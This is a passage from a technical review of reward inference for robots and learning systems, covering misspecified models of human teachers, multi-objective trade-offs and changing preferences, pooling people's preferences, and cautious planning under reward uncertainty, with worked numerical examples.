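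They then used demonstrations from 60 people in a grid with three colours of tile, each of which could be safe or costly. The researchers who collected the data had told some participants that another person would learn from their route, and had paid them for that learner's success. As expected, when people were simply acting, a robot that assumed they were teaching did worse than one that took their actions literally. But it did no better than the literal robot even when people were trying to teach, although it had worked well with simulated teachers. Only 70% of the people trying to teach fit the teaching model better than the literal one. When that mixture was simulated, the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching fell to 90%, which was still above the literal robot's, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

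A mixture of the two models predicted the teachers' behaviour much better but inferred their rewards no better. This can happen when a model improves at predicting behaviour that already identifies the reward but gets worse at predicting ambiguous behaviour, from which the reward is harder to infer. For the same reason, the model that best predicts when people will push or take over may not be the best one for revising a reward. For now, the literal assumption is the safer default because it limits the harm from misreading a teacher, although it does not help the system detect when someone is teaching.

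### Options the person did not have

A system can also guess wrongly about which other options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they never noticed the cheaper ones. If a robot assumes the shopper saw both, it concludes that they like flashy packets and high prices.

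*I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) applies the idea to a person who is guiding a robot arm carrying coffee and cannot avoid spilling at least three quarters of the cup. Suppose the robot considers two rewards, one that subtracts a point for each quarter spilled and one that adds a point, with equal prior probabilities and β = 1. The person spills three quarters. If the robot's calculation includes every amount from none to the whole cup, in quarters, the probability that the person wanted to avoid spilling falls from 50% to 12%. If it includes only the two amounts that were possible, three quarters and the whole cup, the probability rises from 50% to 73%.

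The two papers give opposite advice about whether a robot should assume that the person had too few options or too many. Jonnavittula and Losey recommend assuming too few. They prove that, with a perfectly rational person, assuming too many can make the robot certain of the wrong reward, while the worst result of assuming too few is that the robot learns nothing. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming many. In their simulated grids, the worst errors occurred when the robot's list included a better option that the person lacked and also omitted options that the person had. The person's choice could then be the worst on the robot's list, which led the robot to infer the opposite of the true reward. Average regret in these cases was 2.06, but the median was zero, so a few large errors produced the average. When the robot's list contained all of the person's options plus a better one, average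 regret was 0.23.

These results are compatible because a short list is safe when the person could have done everything on it, but dangerous when it consists of wrong guesses. Jonnavittula and Losey build the list from the person's own demonstrations, adding versions with small slips, fewer joystick commands or steadier commands. When ten people taught a real robot arm three tasks, this method gave more accurate weights and lower regret than assuming that every trajectory was possible. All three tasks prevented people from showing what they wanted, so the study does not show what drawbacks, if any, the method has when users are skilled.

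### Systematic mistakes

The exponential model allows for random slips, but people also make the same mistake repeatedly. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person who heads for a small reward nearby because they do not look far enough ahead to see a larger one. A robot that assumes random slips infers that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one. In simulations, using the wrong model of the person did far more harm than the biases themselves. Some biases made the reward easier to infer when the robot's model accounted for them.

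It is less clear how accurate the model has to be. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that a small bias in the model, chosen to do the most harm, can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. They also identify conditions under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. Under those conditions, gradual improvements to the model are worth making. But people who take over from robots often act no better than the robot would have, so the errors in current models are unlikely to be small.

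### Telling the two kinds of error apart

A low β can mean either that the reward lacks a feature or that the model of the person is wrong. In one test by Bobu and colleagues, people had to keep a cup close to the table, and the reward did include that distance. The highest-scoring trajectory dropped to the table at once and stayed there, but most people lowered the cup gradually. A single demonstration therefore gave a low β, although all twelve together pointed to the right feature. If the robot had responded to that single demonstration by asking for feature traces, it would have been asking people to teach it a feature it already measured.

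The opposite failure is harder to notice. The spilled coffee and the short-sighted route both make good sense under a wrong reward, so a robot could misread them with high confidence. Freedman and colleagues point out that a robot can easily detect that its list of options is wrong when a person does something not on it, and they recommend that the robot then fall back on a safe policy. The robot gets no such signal when its list includes an option the person never had.

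Asking the person could settle some of these cases. Freedman and colleagues propose that robots ask people which options they had, and Merker and colleagues propose asking whether a doubtful feature matters before requesting more demonstrations. Neither paper includes a test of its proposal.

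## How are competing objectives weighed, and reweighed when priorities change?

A system can measure every feature people care about and still trade them off in a way people dislike. Kuutti and colleagues list driving objectives that may conflict: a safe following distance, a desired speed, a central position in the lane, few lane changes and gentle braking. The right balance also changes over time. For example, when fuel prices rise, a haulage company may accept slower journeys that it would have rejected a month earlier.

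Multi-objective reinforcement learning gives each objective its own reward, so a policy receives a separate total for each objective instead of a single number. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026) defines the Pareto front as the set of solutions that no other solution dominates. Improving on one objective from any point on the front means doing worse on another, so choosing a point requires another rule. The usual rule is a weighted sum, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1.

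Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, trained a single policy to drive a simulated truck on a three-lane highway. One reward covered arriving and avoiding collisions, another the driver's wages and a third the energy used, all in euros. The policy takes the reward weights as an input, and they tried 500 weight settings at each of three traffic levels. According to a formula that assumes constant speed, the cheapest speed is 24.04 m/s, which costs 3.68 euros over three kilometres. At every traffic level, the best learned policy matched the formula's cost per metre.

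The researchers had to exclude any policy that crashed. A truck that crashes early uses little energy and little of the driver's time, so a crashing policy would look good on a chart of those two measures alone.

### What a choice reveals about the weights

People find it hard to assign numerical weights to their objectives. Lu, Mannion and Mason (2024), in *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a portfolio manager who cares more about profit than risk but cannot say whether the weight on profit should be 0.7 or 0.8. A small error in the weight can produce a very different policy.

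Choices are easier to interpret. If a driver accepts arriving 5 seconds later to avoid a hard brake, avoiding the brake is worth at least 5 seconds to that driver. If the same driver brakes hard on another day to avoid losing 12 seconds, it is worth at most 12. When the weights on one second of delay and one hard brake add up to 1, the weight on braking is therefore between 5/6 and 12/13, or about 0.83 and 0.92. Further choices can narrow the range, and Lu and colleagues describe a method from 2008 that intersects such bounds.

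Like the strict form of maximum margin planning, this method fails if the driver is inconsistent, for instance by later braking hard to save only 4 seconds. Lu and colleagues instead train an agent that can act under any weights. They have it produce demonstrations, some deliberately imperfect, and train a neural network to infer the weights from them. On three simulated tasks, this approach was faster and more accurate than two earlier methods. Its accuracy with people will depend on how closely their mistakes resemble the agent's.

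### Options that no weights select

Suppose the hospital's delivery robot has three ways to handle a night delivery, each scored on speed and quiet. Driving straight past the wards scores (1, 0), waiting until morning scores (0, 1), and a detour along a service corridor scores (0.4, 0.4). Neither of the other options dominates the detour, since each is worse on one objective.

If the weight on speed is w, the weighted sums are w, 1 − w and, for the detour, 0.4. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so the detour never has the highest sum. Yet a night nurse who wants the medicine reasonably soon and the patients mostly asleep would choose it. An engineer could not find weights that reproduce that nurse's choices, even though they are sensible.

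If the robot may choose at random, it can toss a coin each night between the first two options, giving an average of (0.5, 0.5), which dominates the detour. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that weighted sums can reach every Pareto-optimal policy when policies may be random, but may miss some when policies must be deterministic. Even when random policies are allowed, the weights do not single out the coin toss, because at w = 0.5 it ties with the first two options and training could settle on any of them.

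The coin toss is also an improvement only if the nurse cares about averages rather than individual nights. Suppose the nurse judges each option by its worse score. The coin toss gets 0.5 and the detour gets 0.4 if the nurse applies this rule to the averages. If the nurse applies it to each night separately, the coin toss always gets 0, because every night is either noisy or late, and the detour still gets 0.4. Researchers in this field typically apply the rule to the averages, as *gTLO* (2022) notes, so engineers need to check whether their users do too.

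*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) tested weighted sums on a version of Deep Sea Treasure, a game in which a submarine trades the value of treasure against the time it takes to reach it. The front curved inwards, like the one in the hospital example, and eleven weight settings failed to recover it. A method that keeps a whole set of undominated options while it learns settled after 60,000 steps, whereas the weighted sums kept changing until about 150,000.

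### Minimums, thresholds and bans

The same experiment included the Chebyshev rule, which picks the option with the smallest maximum weighted shortfall from an ideal. If the ideal is (1, 1) and both weights are 0.5, the maximum is 0.5 for each of the two extremes and 0.3 for the detour, so the rule picks the detour. The rule recovered more of the front than weighted sums did but still missed some solutions. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) reports similar results for a smoothed version, which performed better on inward curves but poorly when the front also had gaps.

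A threshold is easier to explain to a user. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a rule that requires a minimum on one objective and then maximises the other. If the nurse requires a speed score of at least 0.3, the direct route past the wards and the detour both qualify, and the rule selects the detour because it is quieter. Raising the minimum to 0.5 leaves only the direct route, so the threshold matters as much as the choice of weights.

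Thresholds also complicate learning, because the best action depends on how much reward the robot has already earned. In ordinary reinforcement learning, rewards add up, so the agent can plan the rest of a trip without tracking past rewards. With a threshold, a robot can slow down outside the wards if it has already met its speed target, but has to hurry if it is behind. The agent therefore needs a running total for each objective. Even that is not enough if the threshold applies to the average over many trips, because the right choice on one trip then depends on the results of the others.

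Some objectives should not be open to trade-offs. Pathare and colleagues' truck could change lanes only if a hand-written check found enough room ahead and behind. Without the check, training produced fewer collision-free policies. *PCHC* (2026), on humanoid robots, lets users set weights on some objectives, but the rewards for the basic task always count, so users can't turn down the weight on staying upright.

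A system could also learn a ban from what people never do. Suppose the delivery robot's current reward predicts that operators would drive it through intensive care on 20% of the night trips where that route was open, but nobody did in 30 such trips. The probability of this is 0.8³⁰, or about 0.12%, under the current reward and 100% under a ban, so a ban makes the records about 800 times as likely. If the reward had predicted 2% instead, the probability would be 55%, and the evidence for a ban would be weak, because rare actions are usually absent from records whether or not people object to them.

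The 30 trips could reflect a large enough penalty rather than a ban, so engineers who infer a ban from routine trips should have someone confirm that it has no exceptions, even for emergencies.

### Policies for changing weights

Retraining a policy every time the weights change is slow, so Natarajan and Tadepalli proposed in 2005 that the system store each policy it has trained, together with that policy's average total on each objective. Suppose policy A earns (8, 2) and policy B earns (5, 6). With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, A scores 6.8 and B scores 5.2, so the system uses A. When the weights change to 0.5 each, A scores 5 and B scores 5.5, so the system switches to B and continues training it.

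Engineers can replace the library with one network that takes the weights as an input. In *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2018) trained such a network on each experience twice, once under the current weights and once under past weights, so that it would not forget how to act when old priorities returned. They compared it with a library in Minecart, a game in which a cart mines two ores while the value of each ore and the cost of fuel vary. The weights jumped every 50,000 steps in one test and drifted continually in the other, reaching a new target every ten episodes. They also tried adding a store of past trajectories chosen for their variety. The table shows average regret (lower is better) over the last 250,000 steps.

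| Method | Rare changes | Rare changes, varied store | Frequent changes | Frequent changes, varied store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One policy, retrained on the current weights | 0.275 | 0.207 | 0.258 | 0.319 |
| Library of policies | 0.139 | 0.063 | 0.670 | 0.709 |
| One network with weights as input | 0.184 | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.064 |

When priorities changed rarely and the store was varied, the library and the single network ended up about equal. When priorities changed often, results were worse with the library than without one. There was too little time to measure how good each new policy was, so overrated old policies stayed in the library. Minecart has only seven regions of weights that need different policies, so the library's size was not the problem.

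de Heuvel, Sethuraman and Bennewitz (2024), in *Demonstration-Enhanced Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, used the single-network approach on two real wheeled robots. Users could shift the weights between taking the shortest path, keeping away from a person and following a demonstrated style, without retraining. The rewards for reaching the goal and avoiding collisions kept a fixed weight. The demonstrated style, circling the person at one metre, was the researchers' own invention and deliberately clashed with the other two objectives. It was a good test of whether the weights worked, but says little about how well the robot would capture a real user's style.

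A network can also ignore the weights. de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, found that the standard measures can miss this failure. The most common measure, hypervolume, is how much of the space of possible outcomes a set of policies dominates. In a multiplayer battle game, an agent that did not receive the weights scored higher (1.33) than the agent that used them (0.37).

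One proposed check is whether each objective's reward rises with its weight. Across 30 weight settings in Tetris, the rank correlations between the two were 0.70 to 0.87, where 1 means they always rise together. In Snake, the correlation was 0.96 for the objective concerning death but −0.66 for another, so raising that weight tended to lower the reward it should have increased. This check is worth running on every weight before giving users a slider for it.

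### Where the current weights come from

Someone still has to supply the new weights. Lu and colleagues' trained network can infer them from a fresh demonstration in a single calculation, without asking the user questions. NAVER LABS Europe's *fast adaptation of reinforcement learned robot navigation skills to human preferences* describes training one adaptable policy in advance and fitting it to a small amount of preference data, so users do not have to wait for new training between rounds of feedback.

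Weights can also change during training for reasons unrelated to anyone's priorities. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) raises the weight on an objective when the model still has much to learn about it and learning it would help with the others, which may speed up training.

Many inference methods treat preferences as fixed. *Promptable Behaviors* (2023), which infers weights from demonstrations, comparisons or spoken-style instructions, makes this assumption explicitly. If preferences can change, a system has to determine how much to rely on people's earlier behavior.

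### How quickly to forget

The simplest method is a forgetting factor, which multiplies the influence of every older observation by a number slightly below 1 each time a new one arrives. Suppose each of a driver's choices gives an estimate of how much extra time the driver would accept to avoid a hard brake, with a random error of about 5 seconds, and the true value then jumps from 10 seconds to 20.

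| Forgetting factor | Typical error when nothing changes | Choices needed to absorb 90% of the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 seconds | 22 |
| 0.99 | 0.35 seconds | 230 |

With a factor of 0.9, the estimate varies by more than a second even when the driver's preferences are constant. With 0.99, it is steadier but takes ten times as long to adjust when preferences change. A sliding window, which uses only the latest observations, has the same trade-off. No single setting is best for both stable and changing preferences.

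Change detection tries to avoid the trade-off by keeping a long memory until predictions start to fail. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, apply it to a system that chooses among several language models' answers for each user. The system sees a rating only for the answer it chose, so if it always picks the predicted favourite, it may never find out that the user has come to prefer another. It therefore picks the answer with the highest value of

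predicted rating + γ × recent error for this user × uncertainty about this answer

where γ sets how much it explores. If the latest prediction was worse than the user's running average, the system also becomes less certain about answers with similar features. It stays confident about the rest. A user who begins to want longer answers has probably not stopped caring about accuracy, and forgetting everything would mean learning that again.

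The test used real ratings from 1,500 people, but the changes were artificial. The researchers reversed some users' ratings, so that the answer each of them had rated highest became the lowest rated. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Users reversed | Random choice | No updates | Updates only | Updates and exploration | With selective forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
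| 25% | 0.548 | 0.604 | 0.631 | 0.649 | 0.651 |
| 50% | 0.542 | 0.541 | 0.601 | 0.616 | 0.641 |
| 75% | 0.537 | 0.480 | 0.621 | 0.640 | 0.667 |

Updating had the largest effect. When three quarters of users reversed their preferences, a system that never updated did worse than choosing at random. Selective forgetting added about 2.5 points when at least half the users changed, but only 0.2 when a quarter did. When half changed, a uniform forgetting factor of 0.999 did about as well as exploration without forgetting, and a factor of 0.99 did worse. When nobody changed, the full method scored 0.681, against 0.684 for updates alone, so looking for changes lowered the score only slightly.

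The reversals were a crude model of how people change. They reversed all of a user's preferences, whereas the argument for selective forgetting is that most changes affect only some of them. A single careless rating can also trigger the detector, because its running average gives 70% of the weight to the latest error. The detector was triggered in about 40% of interactions, and the experiment does not show what happens with users who often rate carelessly.

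Some apparent drift in preferences is really a change of context. If nurses want speed by day and quiet by night, a robot with one set of weights and a short memory will relearn both preferences every 24 hours. Separate weights for day and night would solve this, and each set could have a long memory. In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues build a robot that takes such context-dependent preferences from ordinary language. But if the data is split among four equally common contexts, each estimate has a quarter of the observations and about twice the random error.

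### Whose weights?

Data from different people can conflict, just as one person's old and new data can. In the ratings that Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy used, the same answer could get 85 out of 100 from one person and 40 from another. Hertel, Nguyen and Cabrera let 20 people explore different ways for a robot to move and found that preferences depended on the person and the task, although some, such as liking smooth motion, were common.

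Averaging people's choices makes the most sense when those choices differ mostly because of noise. Pooling them then gives a better estimate of what everyone wants, and it gives a new user a sensible starting point. Language models usually learn from preferences pooled across many people.

Pooling people's comparisons can hide real differences between their preferences. Suppose 60% of staff strongly prefer the robot's fast route and 40% strongly prefer the quiet one. A single reward fitted to all their comparisons, with β = 1, puts the fast route ahead by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points. The fit would be identical if every member of staff slightly preferred the fast route and chose the quiet one 40% of the time. Always taking the fast route would be reasonable if everyone had that slight preference, but when staff are split, it fails 40% of them every time.

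Averaging across people can miss compromises, just as averaging across objectives can. Suppose the scores (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) now represent how much a nurse and a patient like each of three options. No weighting of the two people selects the compromise, (0.4, 0.4). Maximising the score of whoever is worse off does select it, but that rule can give one person too much power. Suppose 99 people score one option 0.9 and another 0.5, while one person scores them 0.3 and 0.4. The rule selects the second option, so 99 people lose 0.4 each for one person to gain 0.1.

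Both rules also assume that scores from different people are comparable. Someone who rates from 10 to 90 moves an average four times as far as someone who rates from 40 to 60. Rescaling everyone to the same range removes this advantage, but it also erases real differences in how strongly people care. Asking people to choose between two options avoids rating scales but does not record how strongly they prefer their choice.

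For a system that serves one person at a time, such as a private car, the group average is at most a starting point. Suppose the delay drivers would accept to avoid a hard brake varies between them with a standard deviation of 3 seconds, and an estimate from a single choice again has a standard error of 5 seconds. The best estimate for a driver then gives a weight of n / (n + 25/9) to their own n choices and the remaining weight to the group average. The weight on the driver's own choices is 52% after three choices and 90% after 25. A driver with unusual preferences will get poor service at first, but it will improve quickly as they make more choices.

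A robot in a shared corridor can't use separate weights for each person, but engineers can still test whether people's priorities differ. They can fit weights to each person and check whether these predict that person's new choices better than the pooled weights do. If so, the hospital has to decide how much a patient's sleep should count against a nurse's time, which more data can't determine.

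## What should a system do in situations its data do not cover?

The methods described so far learn from something people did, such as a push, a takeover or a choice between two trade-offs. When the hospital's delivery robot meets its first wet floor, it has no such data about wet floors. Its reward function still gives every option a score, and a planner that treats those scores as accurate will be no more cautious than it would be on a dry floor.

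Even when the reward has been fitted to data, training can move the policy towards outputs that were rare or absent in that data, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes for language models. *GIFT* (2026), on learned rewards for robots, adds that a reward's scores for unfamiliar inputs can be unreliable whatever its mathematical form.

### What a written reward is evidence of

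Designers usually picture some situations, write a reward and check that it produces good behaviour in them. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, therefore treat the written reward as evidence about what the designers wanted in those situations, and not as a definition of what they want everywhere. They assume that designers are more likely to write a proxy if it leads to behaviour that scores well on the true reward in the training environment:

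P(proxy, given true weights w) ∝ exp(β × w · Φ)

Φ is the average feature totals of the behaviour that the proxy produces in the training environment, and β says how good the designers are at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior over the true weights:

P(w, given the proxy) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w · Φ) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ exp(β × w · Φ′) over every proxy the designers could have written

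P(w) is the prior, and Φ′ stands for the feature totals that each alternative proxy would have produced. If the training environment contains no lava, every proxy leads to a lava total of zero, so the formula multiplies the lava weight by zero both in the numerator and in Z(w). If the prior also treats the lava weight as independent of the others, the posterior for it is the same as the prior, whether the designer wrote 0 for lava or forgot about it.

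The same reasoning applies to some cases of reward hacking. If two sensors always agree in training about where the target is, only the sum of their weights affects behaviour, so the posterior does not determine which sensor matters. Demonstrations similarly lack information about the neglected features that Merker and colleagues studied.

Calculating Z(w) exactly would require solving a planning problem for every possible proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either sample a limited number of proxies or use an approximation based on maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. For the approximation, they compute how a robot would behave under the written reward in the training environment, then treat that behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it β times.

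### Planning for a bad case

Averaging over the posterior would waste the information about uncertainty, because with a weighted sum it gives the same plan as using the average weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a set of weights from the posterior and choose the trajectory whose lowest score is highest:

chosen trajectory = the one that maximises the minimum of w · Φ(trajectory) over the sampled weights w

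A stricter version takes the minimum separately at each step and adds up the results. In a preliminary comparison, it worked better with a small sample. It can use a different set of weights to penalise each dangerous terrain, whereas the whole-trajectory version needs a single set that penalises all of them.

Suppose the delivery robot has a sensor for wet floors, but its engineers tested the robot only in dry corridors. Crossing a wet patch saves time worth 3 points compared with going round. The weight on crossing water could be −10, 0 or +10, with equal probability, so crossing is worth −7, 3 or 13 points more than going round. A planner that uses the average crosses, because the average is 3, while a worst-case planner goes round because the minimum is −7.

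One recording can resolve the question. The table shows what happens when an operator at a similar patch takes the detour and the robot interprets that choice using the exponential formula with β = 1.

| Weight on water | Value of crossing | Probability before | Chance that an operator with this weight takes the detour | Probability after the detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −7 | 33.3% | 99.9% | 95.5% |
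| 0 | +3 | 33.3% | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| +10 | +13 | 33.3% | 0.0002% | 0.0002% |

The average value of crossing drops to −6.5, and both planners now go around. If the robot allows for a 10% chance that operators choose at random, the probability of −10 rises only to 87%, but the average value is still −5.2.

The prior matters as much as the planning rule. Engineers who are sure nobody would want wheels in the water could rule out +10 from the start. The average value of crossing would then be −2, and even the averaging planner would go around the water without any recording.

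The result of worst-case planning also depends on what counts as zero. The scores above measure crossing relative to going round. If the engineers set crossing to zero instead, going round would be worth 7, −3 or −13, and the same rule would send the robot through the water. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered setting the starting state to zero, which makes an uncertain robot stay where it is, and setting the average features from training to zero, which makes it fall back on familiar behaviour. The second option worked best in their tests, probably because a familiar kind of route was usually still available.

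The other problem is that a strict worst-case rule ignores how unlikely the worst case is. If the recorded operator had crossed the patch, the probability that the weight was −10 would have dropped to about 0.05%, but a planner that guards against every possible weight would still avoid the patch. A planner that samples 100 weights would include −10 about 5% of the time, and one that samples 1,000 would include it about 37% of the time. The number of samples therefore partly determines how cautious the robot is.

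### The lava experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid where a robot travels to a target. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, and the researchers counted the runs that entered it. In the simpler versions, the robot had either a feature for each terrain, including lava, or two sets of terrain sensors whose readings matched in training but differed on lava.

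The harder versions had no lava feature. Each cell produced 50 raw measurements whose typical values depended on the terrain. The intended scores were 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. One proxy came from a linear regression on 1,000 examples of these familiar terrains, and another came from a classifier that labelled each cell as target, dirt or grass.

Robots that followed the proxy literally entered lava more often than robots that combined inverse reward design with worst-case planning. With the regression, the results were much the same as in the simpler versions, even though nobody had specified what lava was, because lava's measurements were unusual and the sampled weights gave it different rewards. The classifier made the task much harder for every method. It assigned each lava cell to a familiar terrain, sometimes the target, before the reward scored it, and uncertainty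 about the reward cannot help once an earlier part of the system has confidently mislabelled the danger.

The experiments used small grids and no human designers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that their robot would avoid a "giant pot of gold" as readily as lava. The prior has to include something close to the true reward, so the robot cannot recognize hazards that its features cannot represent.

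### What caution costs

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) measured this drawback with rewards inferred from demonstrations. Its smallest example resembles the wet patch. One tile on the shortest route has an unknown reward, and the single demonstration is consistent with either crossing the tile or going round it. When the robot plans with the average, it values crossing at 8.0 and going round at 5.2, so it crosses. When it subtracts two standard deviations, the value of crossing falls to 2.7 and the robot goes round.

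They then compared planners on 100 random grids of 64 cells, each with five short demonstrations that covered at most 25 cells. The cautious planner maximised its average score over the worst 10% of rewards in the posterior, which is less extreme than planning for the single worst case. ValueWalk, the reference, is a slow sampling method. QVIRL is the paper's faster approximation, and AVRIL is an older approximation. A score of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches the best policy for the true reward. The last two columns evaluate every policy under ValueWalk's posterior.

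| Source of the posterior | Planner | True reward | Average over the posterior | Average over the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | Average | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk | Cautious | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL | Average | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL | Cautious | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL | Average | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL | Cautious | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |

With the reference posterior, cautious planning lowered average performance by 4.4 points and raised worst-case performance by 2.2. With QVIRL, it lowered the average by 16.8 points and raised the worst case by 0.7, well within the margin of error. AVRIL's posterior was badly overconfident (its 90% intervals contained the true reward only 52% of the time), and cautious planning with it helped on every measure. But a planner that averaged over a better posterior still did far better than a cautious planner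 using AVRIL's, so improving the uncertainty estimate helped more than planning cautiously with a poor one.

The best policy for the true reward scored −4.1 over the worst 10%, lower than any planner in the table except AVRIL's averaging one, because it entered cells that the demonstrations had left uncertain but that turned out to be fine. Ideal behaviour can therefore look reckless when judged by its worst-case score, which supports the objection that worst-case planning stops useful work.

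One reply is to make caution adjustable. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a formula for language models that covers several existing rules:

cautious reward = −τ × log(average of exp(−r/τ) over the possible rewards r)

When τ is very large, the formula gives the ordinary average, and as τ approaches zero it gives the worst case. In between, it gives roughly the average minus the variance divided by 2τ. Before any recording of the wet patch, crossing it is worth 1.4 at τ = 20 and −2.2 at τ = 5, and the robot's decision changes at about τ = 10. The formula makes the tradeoff explicit, but someone still has to decide how much lost time to accept to avoid one accident.

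### Caution with a learned reward model

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) tested a penalty for unfamiliarity on a reward model for language. A small language model wrote up to 512 answers to each question, and the reward model picked one. As the number of answers increased, accuracy rose at first, then fell because larger sets contain more odd answers that the reward model overrates.

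To detect such answers, the researchers trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers to school mathematics problems. Its predictions are worse on unfamiliar answers, so the researchers subtracted a multiple of the prediction error from the reward. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. GSM8K is the set of school problems, MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard covers other kinds of reasoning.

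| Test | Reward alone, best number of answers | Reward alone, 512 answers | Reward minus penalty, 512 answers | Penalty alone, 512 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The penalty helped on all three tests, although the second network had seen only school problems. But on the two harder tests, ignoring the reward and picking the most familiar answer worked best. The right amount of caution therefore depends on how bad the reward model is, which engineers may not know for a new kind of question.

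Familiarity is also not the same as correctness. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the penalty demoted a long, wrong answer that had also ignored the required format, so some of the gain may come from enforcing the format. They criticise an earlier method as too conservative because it holds back all unusual answers equally. Their own penalty is more selective, but it could still demote a correct answer written in an unusual style. Using a more powerful second network made the results slightly worse, because it predicted the reward model's activity well even on unfamiliar answers.

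### Choosing situations to test

Caution also limits what a system can learn during operation. A robot that always goes around the water never gets to where an operator would signal it to go through, so its own records cannot correct its caution. People avoid danger too, so recordings are scarce where mistakes would do the most harm. Their detours are strong evidence, as the wet-patch example shows, but only if somebody encountered the hazard and had another route.

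Alternatively, the system can look for the missing data. If the delivery robot knew the weight on water, it would go around the water when the weight is −10 and cross it otherwise, earning 0, 3 or 13 points depending on the weight, an average of 5.3. Without that knowledge, the averaging planner earns 3 and the worst-case planner earns 0. A reliable answer about the weight would therefore add up to 2.3 points for the averaging planner and up to 5.3 for the worst-case planner. After one recorded detour, it would add only 0.14 points for either.

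*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) uses a related calculation to choose test environments while designers are still writing the reward. The method keeps a posterior over rewards, based on every version the designer has written. It estimates how much the designer's next revision would reduce the uncertainty in each candidate environment, and proposes the one with the largest reduction. The designer watches how the current reward performs there and revises it. For the hospital robot, watching an operator choose at the wet patch would provide about 0.84 of the 1.58 bits needed to identify the weight, while another dry corridor would provide no information about water.

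He and Dragan tested this on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane among other cars and obstacles. With simulated designers, the proposed environments led to better rewards than random environments or those with the most traffic and obstacles close by. Fourteen robotics experts then designed rewards over four rounds with each method. The rewards from the proposed environments led to the fewest violations, such as collisions or leaving the road, in environments the experts had not seen.

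Some of the most useful environments looked easy. In one, the car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other cars. In others, it narrowly missed something without breaking any of the researchers' rules, so a search for rule violations would have overlooked the problem. But the method can only propose environments that its simulator can generate, and He and Dragan note that it works best when these include everything the car will meet in use. If the simulator never generates a wet corridor, for example, the method cannot reveal a problem with wet floors.

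### Asking about imagined behaviour

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents ReQueST, a method that lets a person give feedback on dangerous situations without the system entering them. ReQueST learns a model of how the environment responds to actions, uses it to generate imagined trajectories, and has a person label each step as good, neutral or unsafe. It trains several neural networks to predict the labels and uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty.

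ReQueST creates four kinds of trajectory. One maximises disagreement between the networks, and another maximises novelty. A third maximises predicted reward, so that the person can catch behaviour the networks wrongly rate as good. The fourth minimises predicted reward, to check that the networks correctly identify unsafe behaviour.

In one test, a simulated agent had to reach a goal in one corner of a square and avoid a trap near the opposite corner. The agent started near the goal during training but in the corner near the trap during testing. ReQueST's reward model identified every unsafe state, and the agent never entered one. Methods that used feedback only on behaviour in the training environment learned nothing about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

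The set-up made that result almost inevitable, because an agent that starts beside the goal rarely reaches the trap. A fairer comparison used random trajectories from the same learned model. In that comparison, ReQueST's choice of questions mainly reduced the number of labels needed in the navigation task, but it clearly improved the final result in a car-racing game. Programs with access to the true reward provided all the labels.

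People might find some imagined scenes hard to judge. ReQueST has a setting for how realistic the scenes must be. Car racing worked best with fully realistic scenes, while the trap task needed unrealistic ones to reach the unexplored corner. Collecting data to train the model of the environment may also be dangerous, since Reddy and colleagues used random behaviour. They suggest using safe demonstrations and records of past failures instead.

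### Choosing the form of the question

Some kinds of feedback are easier for a person to give than others. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes a robot that chooses both which situations to ask about and what kind of feedback to request, so that it can learn a penalty for side effects. The robot can ask for approval of an action, a correction, a demonstration or a choice between two actions, among other formats. In some formats, the person also says whether the harm is mild or severe.

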